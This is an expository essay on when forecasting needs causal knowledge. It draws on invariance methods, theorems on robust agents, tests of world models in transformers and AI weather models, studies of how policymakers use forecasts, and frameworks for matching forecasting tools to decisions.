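A sailor with a barometer can forecast storms well until people start pushing the needle or carrying the barometer up mountains. Anyone who still forecasts well after these changes presumably knows that air pressure affects the weather and the needle doesn't. Several researchers have argued from this idea that prediction requires causal knowledge when it has to work under enough different conditions.

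### Relationships that survive a change

Suppose that rain upstream raises a river, and that people in a town buy more sandbags when the river is high. With each quantity measured as a departure from its average,

level = rain + ε

sandbag sales = level + η

Let rain and ε each have variance 1, and η variance 0.1. Estimating the river's level from sandbag sales gives a mean squared error of about 0.1, while estimating it from rain gives an error of 1. Sandbag sales, a consequence of the river's level, therefore predict it much better than rain, a cause. Then the shops start running promotions at random, which raises the variance of η to 10. The error of the old sandbag formula rises to about 9.1, while the error of the rain formula is still 1.

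If a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the relationship between those causes and the outcome stays the same when someone changes the causes or other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) call this property invariance in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It holds only if nobody interferes with the outcome directly and there are no hidden confounders.

A formula that predicts a river's level from rainfall fails when engineers release water from a dam, because the river then rises whatever the rainfall. Economic models failed similarly after location shifts, which are sudden changes in the average level of the data.

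Peters and colleagues also use invariance to search for causes. They take data from several environments, find every set of predictors whose relationship to the outcome is the same in every environment, and keep the variables that appear in all of those sets. With records only from before and after the sandbag promotions, the method would identify no causes, because the promotions did not affect the river and a model with no predictors would also pass. If the records also cover a wet year and a dry year, only the model with rain alone passes.

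The method is cautious, because it identifies no cause when the environments are too similar to reveal one. But a relationship can also appear stable because there is too little data to detect a change. Peters and colleagues show examples from experiments that knocked out individual genes. The relationship between some pairs of genes clearly changed, while for other pairs they could not rule out that it had stayed the same.

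### What good choices under every change reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a stronger result about decisions. In their theorem, an agent (a person, a firm or a program) sees some information, makes a choice and receives a payoff that depends on the choice and the state of the world. Someone then changes the world by fixing a variable, shifting its value or choosing between such changes at random with known odds. If the agent makes the best choice after every such change, an observer can work out from its choices the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that influence the payoff, including those the agent never sees.

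The main step in the proof is to find the probability at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a sailor wins $1 for correctly calling "storm" or "no storm". An experimenter tells her that he will set the air pressure low with probability q and otherwise prevent any storm. If low pressure brings a storm 80% of the time, the chance of a storm is 0.8q. The sailor should switch to "storm" when this passes 50%, at q = 0.625. If the experimenter sees her switch there, he can calculate that she believes low pressure brings a storm 0.5/0.625 = 80% of the time.

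The experimenter then pushes the needle down with probability q, and otherwise guarantees a storm. Pushing the needle has no effect on the weather, so if storms normally come 10% of the time, the chance of a storm is 0.1q + (1 − q). The sailor should switch to "no storm" once q exceeds about 0.556. She should switch at the same point if he pushes the needle up instead. The matching switching points reveal that the needle does not cause storms. A sailor who took a low needle to mean an 80% chance of a storm would call "storm" at every value of q.

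The full proof repeats this for one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, which separates direct causes from indirect ones. Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents whose choices are slightly worse than the best. An observer can then recover an approximate causal model, which may miss weak causal links. When the agent's losses are small, the model's errors grow in proportion to them. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after these changes.

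The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable and must know what has changed.
- The best choice must depend on how likely different states of the world are. An agent with one option that is always best needs to know nothing.
- The agent's choice must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. This fits a bet on the weather but not a hospital's choice about nurse visits. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can do without this restriction.
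- The result holds for "almost all" tasks, which excludes rare cases where effects happen to cancel exactly.

Accurate prediction under one set of conditions does not imply causal knowledge. Suppose two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, are each "yes" half the time and agree in 80% of cases. If X causes Y, setting X to "yes" makes Y "yes" 80% of the time, but if Y causes X, setting X leaves Y "yes" only 50% of the time. A forecaster who observes X and predicts Y is equally accurate in both cases, even with unlimited data.

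Choosing well after an intervention already requires knowing something about its effects, so the theorem may seem close to circular, but it shows that good choices for a single payoff are enough to determine the links among all the variables behind it. It does not show that any training method will produce an agent that chooses this well, and no real system copes with every possible change. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have only part of the causal model.

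### Agents whose actions change the world

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do affect what happens next. The result also requires good performance only on average, whereas earlier results required it on every task. The agent must commit to either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes" before making n attempts at some action.

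An agent is given a choice between two goals for 100 attempts, succeeding more than k times or succeeding at most k times. If it switches from the first goal to the second at around k = 30, it must be treating the chance of success as about 30%. With a single attempt, its choice reveals only whether it puts the chance above or below 50%. *General agents contain world models* (2025) likewise finds that an agent that looks only one step ahead can make the best choices without learning the probabilities. If the agent performs well enough, the typical error in the probabilities recovered from its choices shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts.

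We can learn only the effects of interventions from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind. Nayebi proves that these choices do not, in general, determine the answers to counterfactual questions, for the same reason that a trial of nurse visits can't show which patients stayed out of hospital because of a visit.

### Taxi routes and forced detours

These theorems leave open whether models trained only to predict learn any causes in practice. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn of a ride from its origin, destination and turns so far. A street map is a simple causal model of this world because it shows where each turn leads.

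One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, and 97% of its routes between new pairs were the shortest possible. The researchers then replaced some of its turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. Another model learned from random walks through the city.

| Chance of replacing each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
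|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route rides averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of them would include at least one. About a third of the rides failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

The random-walk model did much better, probably because its training included many ways of being off course. It was also about 17 times larger and learned from about 30 times as many rides. Size doesn't explain the gap, because a third model was just as large, and only 3% of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns. That model had learned from 31 million rides that were close to the shortest possible.

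Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model had come nowhere near recovering the street map. The map they drew from its routes included streets running in impossible directions. The model also often treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this conclusion for the random-walk model. They could identify the taxi's position from the model's internal activity at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited that activity to encode a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model usually chose the correct turn from the new position. The model therefore contains an accurate map and uses it to choose turns.

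The researchers traced the model's mistakes to interference. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and late in a long ride, far from the destination, it can treat one intersection as another. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position, success on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

The shortest-route model had no such map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of its intersections, and it completed none of the rides in the hard detour test. So the original conclusion still holds for this model, which was the best at finding short routes.

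### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with simulated planets. Their transformer learned from 10 million sequences of positions and predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had been using Newton's laws to predict orbits.

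The model predicted the forces poorly. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. When the researchers searched for formulas that matched the model's predictions, they found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one group, the formula depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

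In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that changing the design could change the result. The original model divided space into 7,000 bins along each axis and had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the model could see.

| Positions the model can see | Force recoverable from its activity (R²) | Shape of the orbit recoverable (R²) |
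|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model with a long record of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Fitting an ellipse is harder with only two positions. They give the planet's location and approximate velocity, but the model must also account for how gravity will change that velocity.

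The model with the longer history, which relied on ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing by forecast accuracy would therefore pick it. As in Boettiger's simulated fisheries, though, the more accurate model could be a worse guide to a new situation, such as the arrival of a second star. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better in such cases. Their test was also fairly easy, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass.

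The taxi and orbit models were both small by current standards, and each learned from one narrow kind of data. Their failures show that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee causal knowledge, but they are weak evidence about what today's much larger models have learned.

### Weather models that learn from records

Traditional weather models simulate the atmosphere with equations from physics. Machine-learning models learn from past weather data and use a fraction of the computing power. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with the physics-based system of ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. Each system produces a set of forecasts for a tropical cyclone and scores well if many of them place the storm close to where it actually went.

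A machine-learning model called FGN scored better than ECMWF's system on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and another, GenCast, did so on 78%. But both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's average error was below 10%. The bias may come partly from the main historical dataset used for training, which also understates cyclone winds, but later training on better data did not remove it.

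A more direct test for causal knowledge is to disturb a model's atmosphere and see whether it responds as the real one would. Hakim and Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather, an earlier machine-learning model, in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023). In one of four experiments, they added a steady source of heat in the tropics. The model produced the pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts near the heating, and large waves that spread towards higher latitudes. It responded realistically in all four experiments, none of which resembled the training data. This is much better evidence of causal knowledge than a low forecast error, but it covers only four kinds of disturbance.

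Rare events have been harder for AI weather models to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on sudden turns like that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Chalumeau and colleagues cite two other evaluations that found substantial shortcomings on severe cyclones and record-breaking weather. One is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), by Zhongwei Zhang and co-authors.

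Much of this evidence comes from models that give a single forecast, and newer models such as FGN may do better. But Chalumeau and colleagues did not separately analyze storms stronger than any in the training data, so FGN's success in 2025 doesn't show whether it can forecast such storms well. A model could respond correctly to ordinary disturbances and still be wrong about how a storm behaves at an intensity absent from its training data.

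### Tests that can detect causal knowledge

Ordinary accuracy tests can be easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Testing it on more positions of the same kind would not reveal that it lacks this information.

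Researchers learn more by changing something that was fixed or predictable during training, as with the forced detours and the tropical heating. To check the model's predictions, they need to know the right answer after the change, from an experiment, a simulation or established theory. They can also leave some conditions out of the training data and test the model on them. Success is evidence about the kinds of change they tried, and is more convincing when those changes differ a lot from the training data.

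A failure is harder to interpret because a model may contain the right information but use it unreliably, as the random-walk model shows. Looking inside the model can help, but finding information there doesn't prove that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues could read the taxi's current intersection from the shortest-route model in 91% of cases, even though detours ruined its routes. (Beckmann and colleagues' figure of 12.7% is lower partly because it counts every intersection equally, even those taxis rarely pass through.) Beckmann and colleagues also ran a stronger test by editing the information and checking whether the model's choices changed accordingly.

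A model only has to pass the tests relevant to the decision it informs. A hospital that plans to double its nurse visits needs evidence that the model's forecasts hold when visits double, ideally from a trial on some wards. The model does not also have to be accurate if the hospital introduces a new drug or admits different patients.

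## Why do decision-makers ask for the mechanism, and does having it help them?

An energy minister hears that there is a 20% chance of power cuts next winter and asks why. She could be asking for several reasons, and each calls for a different answer.

| What she may want to know | What would answer her | Does it need causal knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| What can I do to lower the risk? | The effect of each option, such as paying factories to use less power | Yes |
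| Will the forecast hold if a power station closes? | What the forecast depends on, and whether the closure changes it | Usually |
| What should we watch in the autumn? | Signs that came before past power cuts, such as low gas stocks | No |
| How do I defend this in parliament? | The evidence, the method and the forecasters' record | Only if she is defending an action |
| Why does another department say 10%? | The assumptions behind both forecasts | No, though the assumptions may concern causes |
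| Are we worrying about the right thing? | Which events would change her plans | Some |

A decision-maker who wants to lower a risk needs to know how her actions would affect it. If she is considering something nobody has tried, she also needs to understand the mechanism. A warning sign can help predict power cuts even if nobody knows why it precedes them. But before refilling gas storage in response to low stocks, a government needs to know whether low stocks cause the cuts.

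The departments can look for the source of their disagreement by splitting up their forecasts. Suppose both think that power cuts will happen only in a cold winter. The department that says 10% puts the chance of a cold winter at 40%, and the chance of cuts if it is cold at 25%. The other could reach 20% by doubling either number. They should ask meteorologists if they disagree about the weather, and engineers if they disagree about how the grid copes with cold. They can find out where they disagree even if both are wrong about the causes.

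### What officials have asked for

Robert Blackwill handled European and Soviet affairs on the US National Security Council staff in 1989 and 1990. In that time he read no National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' formal joint assessments. Jack Davis's *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis*, based on interviews with Blackwill, explains what he wanted instead.

Analysts used to send him memos on why a foreign minister was coming to Washington, after he had already spent weeks shaping the agenda for the visit. He wanted to know what pressures foreign leaders faced at home and how their governments would respond to an American proposal. When a policy was failing, he wanted to know a few possible outcomes and what leverage the United States had over them. His requests about responses and leverage were for causal knowledge. His request about pressures at home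 was partly for plain information, which he could combine with his own understanding of the leaders he dealt with.

Davis, who worked in the CIA's analysis directorate, generalised from such conversations in *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling* (1995). He found that officials wanted solid information and sound arguments so they could reach their own conclusions. He compared the analyst to a football scout, who helps the coach plan the game and does not try to predict the score.

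Davis had a stake in this, since he was arguing for a role that would keep his directorate funded. Blackwill was also unusual, and knew of no colleague who used analysts as he did. James Steinberg, who has worked in both policy and intelligence, is less flattering in *Policymakers Perspective*, where he says policymakers want certainty, which analysis can't provide. A mechanism can't provide it either, because the minister could understand perfectly how power cuts happen and still not know how cold the winter will be.

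A former UK Treasury adviser who now runs a forecasting organisation wrote in a 2026 essay that, in their experience, officials do not care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. Numbers are useful because they replace words like "likely", so two people in a meeting can discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and people building AI forecasting tools for government told the adviser that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. Some ministers could not read a graph properly, and their staff would send back advice that contained a raw percentage.

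This is the testimony of one practitioner, whose organisation provides the sort of help the essay recommends. The practitioner also isn't quite asking for mechanisms. Exposing a disagreement requires people to show their reasoning, which may be wrong, and choosing a question requires only a rough idea of what could affect the plan.

### Government forecasting platforms

US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020, in which staff traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, both figures being approximate. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth than those in analysts' written reports. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more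 accurate than intelligence reports*, disputes the comparison, partly because analysts writing reports are under much more pressure to account for their judgements.

The market had little influence, whatever its accuracy. One person familiar with it estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it over its lifetime. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, describe how it ended. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped launch it. IARPA decided that running a finished product was outside its remit, and the funding ran out.

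Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies made so little use of crowd forecasts. Fifteen cited bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts. Fourteen cited decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and twelve said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two cited a lack of transparency.

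This counts against the view that officials ignored the forecasts because they came without reasons, although the main question was how to make such programmes permanent, which invites answers about budgets and senior sponsors. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, a remark that Samotin and colleagues report under lack of interest. They also asked interviewees what information should accompany a crowd forecast in an intelligence report. Most wanted to know how the platform worked, and some asked who the forecasters were or how well they had done before. Only a few asked for the evidence or reasoning behind the number. Most interviewees seem to have wanted grounds for trusting the forecast, which a good track record can supply.

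Another interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. That is true of some choices. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs a tenth as much as an attack would, and would prevent the whole loss. Evacuation is then worthwhile at any risk above 10%, which includes both 20% and 40%. If evacuation costs 30% as much as an attack, it is worthwhile at a 40% risk but not at 20%.

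Britain had a similar platform called Cosmic Bazaar, run by the office that oversees standards in intelligence analysis. INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that worked with Cosmic Bazaar, reported that the platform had 2,000 forecasters. The Cabinet Office (2024) later sought a supplier of crowd-forecasting software. Cosmic Bazaar has since ended, though its work may resume at a London think tank, according to Sasha Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*. The reason for its closure is unclear, so the American market remains better evidence of what goes wrong.

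Part of the problem may be the questions forecasters are asked. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Collaborative Intelligence*, points out that IARPA's forecasting tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones that were more relevant to policy. It recommends that organisers involve the officials who will use the forecasts in writing the questions. Some European projects already do something like this. Ingber describes a Swedish site where the public answers questions from Ukrainian officials, and a German foundation that asks government bodies in workshops which developments would matter and turns their answers into forecasting questions.

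### How the public weighs explanation against accuracy

Surveys about AI offer some evidence on how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. A system counted as explainable if someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. Participants considered this important, especially for decisions with high stakes or scarce resources. They rated its importance highly for parole decisions and much lower for organising photographs.

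In two of the studies, participants had to choose a point on a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was never accurate. On average they preferred accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high, although they also most wanted an explanation in those cases. But the average preference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions varied widely. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

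People who had longer to think gave a more mixed answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanation as much or more, partly because explanations help people learn and improve their prospects. For example, someone turned down for a job by an AI system wants to know what to change, which is a causal question.

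Other people want an explanation so that they can hold someone responsible. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators got Covid vaccines before frontline healthcare workers did. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. The healthcare workers needed to know what the formula was and who had chosen it, not what causes Covid.

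The explanations in these studies described how a system reached its decision, not what causes the outcome, so nobody was choosing between a forecast and a causal account. In the pneumonia project, readable rules exposed the asthma pattern, but doctors still needed their own causal knowledge to recognize that it was alarming.

### What a forecasting score leaves out

In *Forecasts are not enough*, the researcher Ege Erdil argues that forecasting scores can't be used to measure understanding. To forecast when Chile will next have an earthquake above magnitude 8, Erdil would count how many it had in the past hundred years. An expert who knew in great detail how earthquakes happen, but not when past ones occurred, would do much worse. Someone selling earthquake insurance should prefer the count, but someone who wants to make earthquakes less frequent should ask the expert.

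Erdil's explanation is that understanding is limited to parts of a system. An economist may know exactly how a few parts of the economy affect one another, but inflation also depends on oil supplies, the central bank's reactions and whether a spending bill passes. A simple model fitted to past inflation may capture the combined pattern and forecast better than she does. She could show the value of her knowledge if she could isolate the parts she understands, as physicists do in a laboratory, but that may never be possible in an economy.

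A decision-maker also has many possible actions to compare. Suppose a government must choose one of five budget levels for each of ten programmes. There are almost ten million combinations, far too many to forecast one by one. If a causal model shows that the programmes' effects add up, the government needs only one baseline forecast and estimates of 40 effects, four for each programme. Erdil thinks this is why organisations that act on the physical world have shown little interest in forecasting.

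One reader of the essay suggested testing the argument by asking forecasters causal questions. Erdil, who also makes forecasts, replied that this would not really test it, because a couple of hours of research would probably remove most of an expert's advantage on a specific question. The problem is that forecasting the results of every possible action takes a lot of work. But a comment on the essay points out that a few choices, such as elections, often matter more than the rest, and a single trial can be enough to evaluate one of them. The earthquake expert is also a little artificial, since a real expert would know the dates.

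A more serious problem is that the argument could excuse any expert with a bad record. If people can understand a subject without forecasting it well, someone whose forecasts keep failing can always claim to understand it anyway. *Why forecast* describes a similar dispute among economists after their forecasting errors around the financial crisis. Some valued forecasts only for their accuracy, while others cared more about what they could learn from the errors.

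### Experts with one big explanation

Tetlock's research on expert judgement shows why people should be careful about accepting that excuse. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades. Experts who interpreted most events through one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many ideas and were more willing to change their minds. They were also more overconfident, and they did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field.

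Erdil's argument explains some of this. Tetlock mostly scored forecasts of events, so a low score doesn't prove that an expert was wrong about what a policy would do. But the argument doesn't explain the overconfidence, because an expert who realises that she understands only a few parts of a system should stay close to the base rate when she forecasts the whole. The experts who did better also had ideas about causes, but were less inclined to use one of them to explain everything.

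A minister who asks "why?" risks getting the clearest answer from one of the worse forecasters. A single cause makes a more satisfying story than five causes that partly offset one another.

People also tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They rate their understanding of something like a zipper highly, then lower the rating after trying to explain how it works. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues note in *How causal information affects decisions* (2020) that researchers have found the same illusion about mental disorders, and that concentrating on the causal connections helps people notice what they don't know. The minister may come away with this illusion if she accepts a fluent summary, but if she asks her adviser to go through the steps, one or both of them may discover that some are missing.

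### Whether causal information improves choices

To test whether causal information helps people make better everyday decisions, Zheng and colleagues showed some participants a diagram of the relevant causes. One question was which of four suggestions would best help a new college student avoid gaining weight, and the researchers counted a healthy diet as correct. Another was how a man with type 2 diabetes could avoid needing insulin, and the correct choice combined a healthier meal with exercise.

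In the first experiment, with 1,718 people, the diagram lowered the share who answered the weight question correctly from 89% to 80%. A later experiment repeated both questions with new participants and asked how confident they were. Its diabetes results cover only people with no experience of the disease. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| | Correct | Very confident | Very confident but wrong |
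|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, no diagram | 89% | 83% | 7% |
| Weight, with diagram | 77% | 70% | 13% |
| Diabetes, no diagram | 67% | 42% | 6% |
| Diabetes, with diagram | 87% | 69% | 4% |

The diagram helped people with an unfamiliar problem but hindered them with a familiar one. Their confidence rose and fell with their accuracy. On the weight question, though, confidence fell too little, and the share of people who were very confident but wrong nearly doubled.

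Zheng and colleagues suspect that people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. A follow-up, *Causal information changes how we reason*, supports this, finding that people may make worse choices when they see a conflict between the diagram and their beliefs. It also cites an experiment in which people made better choices when the diagram showed only the causes relevant to the decision, and worse ones when it included extra information. An adviser may therefore help the minister more by explaining only the part of the power system that her choice would affect than by presenting the whole system.

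The experiments used short online questions about other people's problems, whereas officials have more time and more at stake. There is also little evidence on people with direct experience. Only 23 participants in the second experiment had type 2 diabetes, and the fall in their accuracy from 62% to 50% could easily be due to chance. No one received a forecast instead of a diagram, so the experiments can't show which is more useful.

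### Explanations that can fail a test

Someone who wants mechanisms can reply that these criticisms apply to vague explanations. When a mechanism specifies what should happen at each step, others can try to prove it wrong, which makes it harder to mistake a good story for knowledge.

Davis proposed a method for this, which he called linchpin analysis. The analyst names the factors most likely to determine the outcome, states an assumption about each one and defends it with evidence. She then lists the signs that would show an assumption to be wrong, and the events that could reverse the expected course. If an official insists on a quick answer, the analyst still says what it depends on. Davis offers no data on whether this improves judgements. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasts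 to established techniques such as scenario planning. If analysts also put probabilities on their linchpin assumptions, someone could score those probabilities for accuracy.

Checking the steps can also be much quicker than waiting for the final outcome. If one department forecasts a 10% chance of power cuts this winter and another forecasts 20%, a winter without cuts favours the first by only nine to eight. But suppose they disagree because the first expects an old power station to fail on a quarter of very cold days and the second expects it to fail on half. If the station fails on five of ten such days, and the failures are independent, the evidence favours the second department by about four to one, and the minister learns this even if there are no power cuts.

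A mechanism can pass checks of this kind and still have the causes wrong. Before a storm, a barometer's needle falls and then the wind rises, so someone who believed that the needle drove the wind would predict each step correctly. If the minister plans to pay factories to use less power, she needs to predict how much the payment will reduce their use. She can test that prediction before the winter by offering the payment to a few randomly chosen factories and comparing their power use with that of the rest.

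## Which forecasting tool suits which decision?

A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs a forecast of rain, but a ruler deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) use this contrast to argue that economists had concentrated on decisions like the rain dance and neglected the many that resemble the umbrella.

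### When a forecast is enough

Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which may depend on both. Taking slightly more of the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's value if the outcome, Y, stays the same. This value can depend on Y, so calculating it may require a forecast. The second term is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by the action's effect on the outcome, and only this term requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on rain, while the first is zero for a rain dance, which is useful only if it brings rain.

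Suppose you would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $5 to avoid getting wet. Taking the umbrella is then worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 20%. A farmer who would gain $10,000 from rain and can buy a rain dance for $200 needs to know whether the dance raises the chance of rain by more than two percentage points. The starting chance, whether 10% or 60%, doesn't affect the farmer's decision.

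The umbrella decision depends on the causal knowledge that umbrellas keep people dry, but this is already known without a study. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that prediction is enough when the decision-maker already knows how the decision affects the result.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to surgery that replaces worn hips and knees. Recovery takes months, so patients who die within a year gain little from the operation. The researchers used the records of 98,090 older Americans who had it in 2010, building a model from two-thirds of them and testing it on the rest. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% did. (The article's text gives 56%, but only the lower figure fits its statement that this group accounted for a tenth of the futile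 operations.)

In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, almost four-fifths of those turned away. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each group gains from surgery, which is a causal question. The researchers checked this only indirectly, finding that signs of need, such as doctor's visits for joint pain, were about equally common at every level of predicted risk.

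A forecast may be enough to guide one person's decision. If many people make the same decision at once, they can change the outcome, so choosing well also requires understanding the effects of their actions. One driver who avoids a forecast traffic jam barely affects it, but a navigation app that diverts thousands of drivers can clear that jam and cause another.

### Forecasting without an explanation

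The philosopher Robert Northcott argues in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (2017) that researchers should often put prediction first, even if they end up with no explanation. He considers poll aggregators, which forecast US presidential elections by combining many opinion polls and correcting for their known biases. In 2012 several of them picked the right winner in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's national vote share. On the morning of the election, bookmakers still gave his opponent, Mitt Romney, about an 18% chance of winning, and the prediction market InTrade gave him 28%.

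"Fundamentals" models forecast elections from supposed causes of the result, such as economic growth and how long a party has held office. The best of them miss the governing party's vote share by 2 to 3 points on average, which means missing the gap between the candidates by about 5 points, and they often get the winner wrong. Researchers have good data on fewer than 20 elections, and models with quite different economic variables fit that data about equally well. Northcott concludes that these models provide neither good forecasts nor trustworthy explanations.

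A bond trader who wants to know who will win an election should prefer the polls. A campaign manager can also use them to find the close states, but they don't show whether sending volunteers there would win votes. She needs a trial to find that out, however accurate the polls are.

Northcott's other case, weather forecasting, is less purely predictive than he suggests. Forecasters at ECMWF, the European weather centre, found that a realistic figure for the effective height of mountains made some forecasts worse, so they doubled it. They also left out the exchange of heat between ocean and air when including it gave slightly worse results. But the model they adjusted was built on the physics of moving air. The adjusted model has more in common with an economic model after an intercept correction than with an average of polls.

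### Choosing what to estimate

When a decision needs causal knowledge, an agency must still choose what its model should estimate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* and its 2026 successor by Raji and colleagues distinguish several quantities that people loosely call "risk". Y(1) is again the outcome with help and Y(0) the outcome without it, and X is what the agency knows about the person.

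| Quantity | Meaning | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| E[Y ∣ X] | Risk under whatever treatment people received in the past | Past practice will continue and the action doesn't affect the outcome |
| E[Y(0) ∣ X] | Baseline risk | The effect of help is already known, or the worst off should come first |
| E[Y(0) ∣ X] and E[Y(1) ∣ X] | Risk under each option | Someone wants to compare the options for one person |
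| E[Y(1) − Y(0) ∣ X] | The effect of help | Scarce help should go where it does most good |

A risk score can be useful for one decision but a poor guide to another. US courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. A judge considering jail knows how it would change that risk, since a detained defendant can't skip the hearing, and has to weigh the prediction against the defendant's loss of liberty. Some courts use the same score to choose people for supervised release, which ranges from an electronic tag to help from a social worker. A high score doesn't show that supervision would help. The effects of supervision are uncertain, and closer surveillance may catch more breaches of the rules and leave some people worse off.

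Estimating the bottom two rows requires a trial, or records that cover similar people with and without help and have no hidden confounders. The first row looks easier to estimate, but its estimates can go out of date. If a court starts sending text reminders, a model trained on earlier defendants will overestimate the risk of absence, an error that critics have called a "zombie prediction".

Improving an estimate may also be a poor use of money. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* compares the gain from improving a predictor with the gain from expanding a programme. In the nurse-visit example, 100 visits prevent 12.5 returns to hospital if the nurses choose patients at random and 15 if they visit only severe patients. Another 20 random visits would also bring the total to 15. If those extra visits cost less than building and running the model, the hospital should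 hire more nurses instead.

### The tools compared

| Tool | Question it answers | What it needs | How to check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | What comes next if the pattern continues? | Past values | Compare later errors with those of "same as last period" | The level shifts suddenly |
| Prediction markets and tournaments | How likely is this event? | Informed people and a question with a clear answer | Calibration and proper scores | Few traders, a badly worded question, longshot bias |
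| AI forecasters | How likely are these thousand events? | Recent news and data | Proper scores on events after the forecast | Shared mistakes, unprecedented change |
| Conditional forecasts | What should we expect if we learn that X has happened? | A forecast for each condition | Score the condition that comes about | Confounders, if someone reads them as effects |
| Mechanistic simulation | What follows if we change this part? | The causes and their strengths | Test single steps and known interventions | A cause is missing or has changed |
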